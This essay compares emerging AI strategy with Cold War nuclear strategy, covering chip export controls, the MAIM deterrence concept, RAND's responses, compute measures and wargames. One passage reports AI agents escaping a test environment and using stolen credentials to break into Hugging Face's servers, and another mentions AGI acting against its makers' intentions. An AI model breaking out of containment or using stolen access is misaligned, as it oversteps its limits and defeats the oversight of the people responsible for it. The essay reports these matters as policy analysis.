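AI strategists have no single client, because companies decide what to build and when to release it. A government can still act alone on anything it controls, such as exports. The clearest case of a think tank idea becoming AI policy is the American restriction on selling advanced chips to China.

Some of the groundwork came from CSET, a Georgetown centre funded by Open Philanthropy. In 2020 Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn argued that the United States and its allies should restrict China's access to chip-making machines, so that it would keep depending on democracies for chips. In March 2021 a national commission on AI also recommended tighter controls on this equipment, and wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead in chip-making. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, sat on the commission.

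By then people from CSET were moving into government. Matheny took a senior White House post on technology and national security in 2021 and left in 2022 to become president of RAND. Tarun Chhabra, another CSET researcher, ran technology policy on the National Security Council staff, and Khan joined him there. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips and advanced chip-making equipment to China.

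CSET does not deserve all the credit. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei and pressed the Dutch government to withhold the most advanced chip-making machines. Unlike Khan and Flynn's proposal, the rule that officials adopted covered finished chips as well as machines, which gave China a stronger reason to make its own. The aim had also grown. A few weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, the National Security Adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

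Later governments changed the policy repeatedly. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made versions of its chips that fell just within the limits, and the Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2023. In 2025 the Trump administration first blocked Nvidia's H20 chip and then allowed it, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue from its sales in China. That December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 per cent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider licences for chips of that class case by case, instead of presuming refusal. The controls on equipment and on the very best chips stayed in place.

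CSET found a client about as able to act as the Air Force had been, at least on one subject. But its founder and several colleagues left for government when it was only about two years old, whereas RAND's strategists had most of a decade to develop their ideas before Washington hired them. The people from CSET took office with good evidence about supply chains and a fairly old policy tool, and a later president treated the restrictions as something to trade.

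### Inside the companies

A company is usually the client that can decide whether to release a model or slow development, and the strategists closest to it are its own employees. The Anthropic Institute, for example, works under one of the company's founders. If someone there concluded that Anthropic should stop building larger models, that person would be contradicting an employer, without anyone in between as Collbohm was between RAND's analysts and their client.

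Employers can also restrict what staff publish. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI, resigned in October 2024 partly because he had come to find the company's limits on publishing too restrictive, though he thought some limits were reasonable. OpenAI disbanded his team. Earlier that year, after public criticism, OpenAI had dropped terms under which former employees could lose shares they had already earned if they disparaged the company.

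The people dismissed in October 2026 were safety researchers rather than strategists, but the dismissals are the best recent evidence of how a company treats staff who deal with outside critics. They followed an incident, disclosed by OpenAI in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

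On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers, whom it later identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but did not say what the information was.

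*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) covers the three's open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and the company's response. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, and had given him no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three also feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

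The two accounts could both be partly true. The researchers could have broken a rule about confidential material while doing what they thought the investigation needed, and a company has good reasons to protect such material, some of which could help attackers. Outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was proportionate without knowing what the researchers shared. Whether or not it was, an employee who has seen three people lose their jobs in a dispute involving an outside safety group will probably say less to the next evaluator, even one the company has invited in.

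When LeMay resisted the base study, Wohlstetter could appeal to the Air Force chief of staff and the Defense Secretary, who both outranked LeMay. A company's employees can go over their managers' heads only to the board, unless the law provides another route. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, provides a limited one. It forbids developers to punish employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager able to deal with it. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who talks to one has to rely mainly on the company's own rules. A company could remove much of the doubt by agreeing with the evaluator in advance which employees may speak to it and what they may disclose.

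## What AI strategy has produced so far

Since early 2025, think tanks, one AI company and a few independent writers have published strategies for a world with AI far more capable than people. Judged by whether its ideas are new and change what analysts or planners do, the field has produced one concept, with a name drawn from the Cold War, that much of the later work responds to.

### A threat to sabotage a rival's AI

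*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a government would sabotage a rival's project before it produced superintelligence. If the rival lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate everyone else. Either outcome would put the government's survival at risk. Each power can work out that the others would respond this way, so none dares to try for dominance. Hendrycks and his coauthors think the AI powers are already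 in this position and need to keep it stable.

Sabotage might escalate from spying and hidden interference in a training run to open cyberattacks, and then to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain this ladder to each other in advance, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections, so that a limited attack doesn't start a war. Nuclear strategists had similar ideas, including Kahn's escalation ladder and Brodie's wish to spare cities.

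MAIM is named after Mutual Assured Destruction, the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being struck first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr of RAND argues that MAIM reverses that logic, because peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to make one.

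Whether he is right depends on whether a data centre is more like a bomber or a city. Exposed bombers invite attack and exposed cities do not, because only the loss of the bombers takes away the victim's power to retaliate. A nuclear power that lost its data centres would still have its missiles, so in that respect data centres resemble cities. But a project about to produce a decisive weapon looks much more like an exposed bomber.

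James Fearon, in the Perry World House collection, doubts that AGI would produce such a weapon. He argues that nobody could safely test a plan to destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces at once, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off networks. If he is right, the fear behind MAIM is exaggerated. Karl Mueller of RAND adds in the same collection that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, so an exaggerated fear could still start a war.

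### When sabotage would pay

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was RAND's first critique of MAIM. Mazarr later summarised its objections. Without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also block the attack.

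A calculation with invented numbers shows how these objections fit together. Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival succeeded, and 30 from retaliation and other harm if it attacked. Let s be the chance that an attack stops the rival's project, and q the chance that the rival would succeed without one. The government's expected loss is 100q if it waits and 30 + 100q(1 − s) if it attacks, so attacking is better when q is greater than 0.3/s.

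| Situation | Loss if rival succeeds | Chance sabotage works | Attack if rival's chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few, fragile targets | 100 | 90% | 33% |
| Harder targets | 100 | 50% | 60% |
| Hundreds of dispersed targets | 100 | 25% | Never worthwhile |
| Rival gains only a modest lead | 40 | 90% | 83% |

Mazarr's point about hundreds of targets belongs in the third row, where the threat is empty. He also expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across fields, which would put governments in the fourth row. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, draws the same distinction. If AI improves gradually, the country that is behind has little reason to attack, but if a small lead suddenly becomes decisive, it has a strong reason.

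MAIM depends on the case in the first row, where a government should attack once it thinks its rival has slightly more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding. At that threshold, nearly two attacks in three would hit a project that was going to fail anyway. Protecting the bombers was valuable in Schelling's model of surprise attack because it raised this kind of threshold. MAIM requires a low threshold to frighten the country in the lead, but a low threshold also makes a mistaken attack more likely.

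Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since published a response to critics. One possible defence is that deterrence has never required a precise threshold. NATO, for example, did not announce exactly which Soviet move would bring nuclear war. Another is that a government may lose little by covert sabotage. If it loses 5 instead of 30, the first threshold falls to about 6 per cent and the threat becomes easy to believe. But two governments that lose so little by sabotage may keep sabotaging each other, as the countries do in Root's model. Mueller also points out that the victim of a covert attack may not know whom to punish.

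The threat itself isn't new, since von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build up its nuclear forces. Hendrycks and colleagues added the claim that two rivals who both make such a threat can coexist in a stable balance. RAND analysts have put considerable effort into that claim, so the concept narrowly passes the test. But according to Mazarr, American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as building the best model.

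### Surviving an attack

RAND's replies to MAIM draw on the idea of the second-strike force. Mazarr calls his version Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, though he admits that neither would fully trust the other's promise. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese progress and keep investing so that it never fell far behind. Above all, it would make its AI industry and the rest of society harder to damage by dispersing and hiding facilities, protecting power and water systems, and preparing people to cope when systems fail. An attacker would gain little and could expect retaliation.

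Frelinger and Mueller (2026) say that their strategy, set out in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, was inspired by what stabilised the nuclear rivalry. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack meant absorbing it and still being able to strike back. Their strategy would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons quickly, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. They want the United States to avoid disaster however AGI develops and to have as many choices as possible afterwards.

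Both proposals apply a sound old idea to a new target. But Wohlstetter's contribution was to calculate how many bombers would survive under each basing system, and at what cost. The equivalent for AI would be to estimate how much computing power would survive a given attack, and what it would cost to disperse or bury it. The answer isn't obvious. Dispersing bombers at home usually cost more than it saved, and training a large model usually requires many chips working closely together.

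*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a different argument for resilience, one that does not draw on nuclear strategy. It starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex and tightly connected systems will sometimes fail however careful their operators are. It therefore measures national success by the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A slower country that gains 8 a year from AI and loses 1 is ahead of a faster one that gains 10 and loses 4. On this view safety is a way of competing, which might persuade officials who think it slows their country down. The argument also gives a country a reason to be careful whatever its rival does, which none of the strategies based on deterrence does.

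### Lists of problems and choices

Much of the other work organises the subject without proposing a theory. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gave a Senate subcommittee five problems against which to check American defence strategy. The first is a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate in kind. The second is a slower shift in power towards the countries that adopt AGI best, which may not be the ones that invent it. AGI could also teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons, or act on its own against its makers' intentions. Finally, the race to develop AGI could itself cause a war.

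On Mitre's list, the wonder weapon and the unstable race are nuclear ideas. The other problems fit AI better, and the fourth, AI that pursues its own aims, has no nuclear counterpart. The list makes it harder for officials to treat AGI only as a race with China, but it gives no guidance for when two of the problems conflict, as they would if making AI safer meant falling behind.

RAND published its longest answer to that question in September 2026. Clark (2026), who works at Anthropic, summarises it in his newsletter, *Import AI 473*. RAND recommends a strategy called Freedom of Action, which means spending money now to keep several choices open. The United States would invest in AI safety and in sharing AI's benefits, learn to monitor frontier systems at home and abroad, and develop the technology to verify agreements. It would also overhaul its security agencies and write emergency plans.

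RAND compares seven archetypal strategies and says the choice between them depends on five uncertainties: how close AI is to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme. The last column of the table below shows how these uncertainties apply to each strategy.

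| Strategy | What the United States would do | When it makes most sense |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress others | A decisive lead is possible and America can keep it |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a group that includes China | Coexistence and cooperation are both possible |
| Preparedness | Coordinate informally, with voluntary commitments and outside testing | Coexistence is possible and formal agreement is hard |
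| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable worldwide halt above set thresholds | Danger is close and countries can agree to hold back |
| Deterrence | Halt its own frontier work and, if necessary, destroy foreign programmes | Danger is close, agreement fails and suppression works |
| Continuity of society | Build hardened, self-sufficient settlements | Everything else has failed |
| Acceleration | Rely on markets and competition to produce safety along the way | Holding AI back is more dangerous than developing it |

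The method resembles Wohlstetter's habit of checking an answer against different assumptions. He found one basing system that did best against every size of attack, but no AI strategy does best in every case. Even with only two possible answers to each uncertainty, there are 32 combinations. Keeping options open is therefore sensible advice, but some options will close without anyone deciding to close them. A moratorium, for example, becomes harder once many countries have the means to train a dangerous model, so a government that waits to see how close the danger is may be choosing against one without meaning to. Clark thinks the United States is in practice following the acceleration strategy, which he compares to improving a car's engine while ignoring its brakes.

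Writers on AI strategy have not settled on a common vocabulary for the archetypes. Ten months earlier, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) had offered a set of six in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, and complained that comprehensive strategy was getting relatively little attention. *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, covers a narrower question: how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as AGI emerges. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published it in August 2026. Stokes writes that this subject has had less rigorous attention than the question of whether AGI is achievable (CNAS, 2026). The report draws more on the study of great-power rivalry than on nuclear strategy.

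In a RAND paper, Predd and colleagues conclude that two camps are arguing past each other, one insisting on rapid progress and the other treating AI as a threat to human existence. A Fudan University centre published a Chinese version, and its editors highlighted the paper's claim that the United States and China, though rivals, both want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". Schelling made his name by showing that opponents share interests. The paper's claim is a less developed version of that idea, because it does not yet identify a particular act that both governments would regard as a step towards such a future.

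### Measuring and limiting computing power

Controls on computing power owe less to nuclear strategy than MAIM does, but they have had far more effect. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, tracking where they are and keeping them from dangerous groups, but the idea is older than their proposal. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces it partly to early papers by Nick Bostrom on openness in AI, and to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI whose contributors included Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark. These writers worried about misuse in general, but according to the Cairo Review, the worry narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022.

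Governments can count chips more easily than algorithms or data. Export controls are an old tool, but AI strategists added the idea of using computing power to measure a model's likely danger. That changed what planners did, as seen in the American rules on chips and the thresholds in California and New York law. It is the field's clearest success by the novelty test. The measure may not last, though, since several of this year's strongest models fell below the legal threshold.

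Pruet and colleagues suggest measures for a later stage, when running AI matters as much as training it. National Inference Compute would be the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency would be the time a government needs to redirect that capacity to a national purpose. If one country has ten units of computing spread among companies and needs six months to redirect them, while its rival has four units and needs a week, the rival would have more usable computing in a three-month crisis. Both measures are modest ideas, as counting surviving bombers was, but planners could adopt them.

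Computing power is also central to the most ambitious proposal for an agreement, AI Futures' *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others. In this scenario the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and they advance together slowly enough that superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The two countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction".

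In AI 2040 the agreement comes first, although that phrase makes the plan look like MAIM. MAIM relies on each government guessing what a secretive rival is doing. In AI 2040, openness lets every country see how far the others have got, so a government would be less likely to destroy a harmless project. The nearest precedent is the 1972 treaty on missile defences, in which both superpowers agreed to leave themselves largely open to attack. Public research would also help more people build dangerous systems, so the plan depends on its guardrails.

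In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a smaller agreement. Military and civilian AI often work the same way, so checking an arms control treaty would mean prying into a country's economic and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that makes military systems recognisable, for example through special hardware or watermarks. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from lucrative markets.

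The editors call the idea novel. Unlike ordinary arms control, it tries to make weapons distinguishable before anyone tries to limit them, and it gives companies a commercial reason to take part. Its weak point is that a government that wants to hide military AI could run a civilian model for military purposes without changing the model, so the cartel would need some way of detecting that use.

### How anyone can test these ideas

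Like the nuclear strategists, AI strategists can't try out their theories, so RAND relies on games. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which a mock National Security Advisor leads participants through a crisis that is also a sign of larger changes to come. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) synthesizes 26 games about severe economic disruption. Participants identified the capabilities and plans governments would need before public trust, the economy and control of the technology began to fail together.

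Games like these are good for revealing what officials lack, such as a legal power or someone to call. They are much less useful for judging whether a strategy would deter China, because the players are not Chinese leaders and know that nothing they do will hurt anyone.

AI Futures uses a method it calls scenario scrutiny, in which a writer tries to tell a detailed, plausible story of a policy succeeding and often finds that the policy depends on something unlikely. The method takes little effort, and AI Futures has applied it to its own plan. Its limit, which Rapoport would have noticed, is that the same people choose the policy, the opponent's reactions and the ending, so a consistent story shows that a plan could work but doesn't show how likely it is to.

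The table compares the main ideas. "Known action" means action by a government or company that is on the public record.

| Idea | Main ancestry | Testing so far | Known action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Mutual Assured Destruction, preventive war | Published criticism; related formal models | None |
| Resilient Equilibrium and Rideout | Second-strike force | Argument | None |
| Five hard problems | Partly nuclear | Argument; some overlap with RAND's games | Testimony to the Senate |
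| Freedom of Action | Planning under uncertainty | Comparison of seven strategies | None |
| *Superpowers and AGI* | Rivalry between great powers | Argument | None |
| AI 2040 | Arms control, Mutual Assured Destruction | Written scenario, tabletop exercises | None |
| AI cartel | Arms control, economics | Argument | None |
| OpenAI's measures of computing | AI policy | Interviews with security leaders | None |
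| Limits on computing power | AI safety research, export controls | Experience since 2022 | US chip rules, state laws |

Nobody has acted on the ideas in AI strategy that are closest to nuclear strategy. That could be because the comparison is poor, or equally because these ideas deal with a crisis that has not happened, while a government can restrict chips today. Wohlstetter had the advantage of studying where to base bombers, which the Air Force had to decide anyway.

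### Four years, nine years, fifteen years

The full report on bomber bases came almost nine years after Hiroshima, and *The Strategy of Conflict* came fifteen years after. Whether AI strategy is slow by comparison depends on the date chosen for its start. If it started with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the field is four years old. Nuclear strategy was that old in August 1949, the month of the first Soviet test. Brodie had published his essays on deterrence by then, but nobody had worked out second-strike forces or crisis stability. RAND's work on AGI began only in December 2023, according to its report *On the Geopolitics of AGI*.

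If we count from 2013, when Armstrong and colleagues first circulated their model of an AI race, AI strategy is as old as nuclear strategy was when Wohlstetter wrote *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, but it has produced nothing as good. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 seems fairer, because few governments or strategists took advanced AI seriously before then.

The time AI strategists have left may matter more than the time they have already had. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if AI keeps improving with more data and computing power, though he adds that other researchers are sceptical. AI Futures expects smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years. A group that worked at RAND's pace would deliver its equivalent of the base study nine years after ChatGPT's release, in late 2031. That is around the end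 of Segal's range, and the subject might be changing beyond recognition by then.

Pruet and colleagues illustrate the problem with submarines. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the decade to 2040 would bring a century of progress at the old rate. By then, the last of America's new Columbia-class submarines would not yet have been deployed, but the science of finding it would already be fifty years beyond what planners had expected by the end of its service. Wohlstetter thought his study would be useful for about seven years, which would be about eight months at ten times the speed.

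But little of the nine years went into the work itself. Wohlstetter's team had its main finding in well under a year, and Kaufmann answered Dulles in ten months. AI strategists write at least as fast, since RAND criticised MAIM within the year. Most of the delay in nuclear strategy came before anyone asked the right question, and after the answer, while the Air Force decided what to do, and faster writing would not shorten either wait by much.

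Some ideas also last longer than others. Missiles soon made the base study outdated, but people still use Schelling's argument about mutual fear because it depended very little on hardware. If AI changes as quickly as its makers expect, a theory of how rivals can reassure each other would be more worthwhile than a detailed study of this year's data centres, though officials are more likely to ask for the data-centre study.

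### AI systems as strategists

AI might shorten the work by doing some of it. Pruet and colleagues report that AI systems can now forecast world events about as accurately as experts, but they list what would enable AI to surpass people at devising strategy and negotiating as an open question. They think the advantage might come suddenly. Suppose an enemy leaves open a supply route that looks attractive but strands an army without fuel twelve decisions later. A planner who can see eleven decisions ahead would fall into a trap that one who can see twelve would avoid. A small improvement in foresight would then decide the outcome, and the side with more computing could set traps that the other couldn't detect.

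For *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini strategic scenarios, had them react to one another's moves and then discussed the results with them. The models probed for advantage and suggested a future in which AI agents trade dozens of moves a day. Even models aware of the dangers of escalation could spiral towards conflict through moves and countermoves. Mazarr calls the evidence anecdotal because he used only a few models and scenarios.

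The result contrasts sharply with the Berlin games of 1961, in which Schelling could not get his human players to start a war, but the two differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. Schelling's players knew what a war would mean for their own families, and they had days to think. AI players make it possible to repeat a game many times, which Schelling could not do. Someone could now run a better test by giving the same crisis many times to officials and to several models, and comparing how often each group escalates.

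In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps is more hopeful. She thinks the dangerous period is the one before AGI, when nobody knows what rivals can do, and that AGI itself might help governments predict one another and avoid misunderstandings. A machine that predicted an opponent's actions correctly would reduce the mutual fear in Schelling's model. Mazarr worries that the speed of AI may make leaders hesitate to overrule an AI adviser when the other side's adviser is already making its next move. He also cites evidence that people tend to hand over tiring judgements to AI.

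No AI system seems to have produced a strategic concept that other analysts have adopted. The public examples of AI helping strategists are more modest. For example, after Mazarr had worked out Resilient Equilibrium, he asked ChatGPT to summarise it and included the answer, which he called "nicely said", in his essay.
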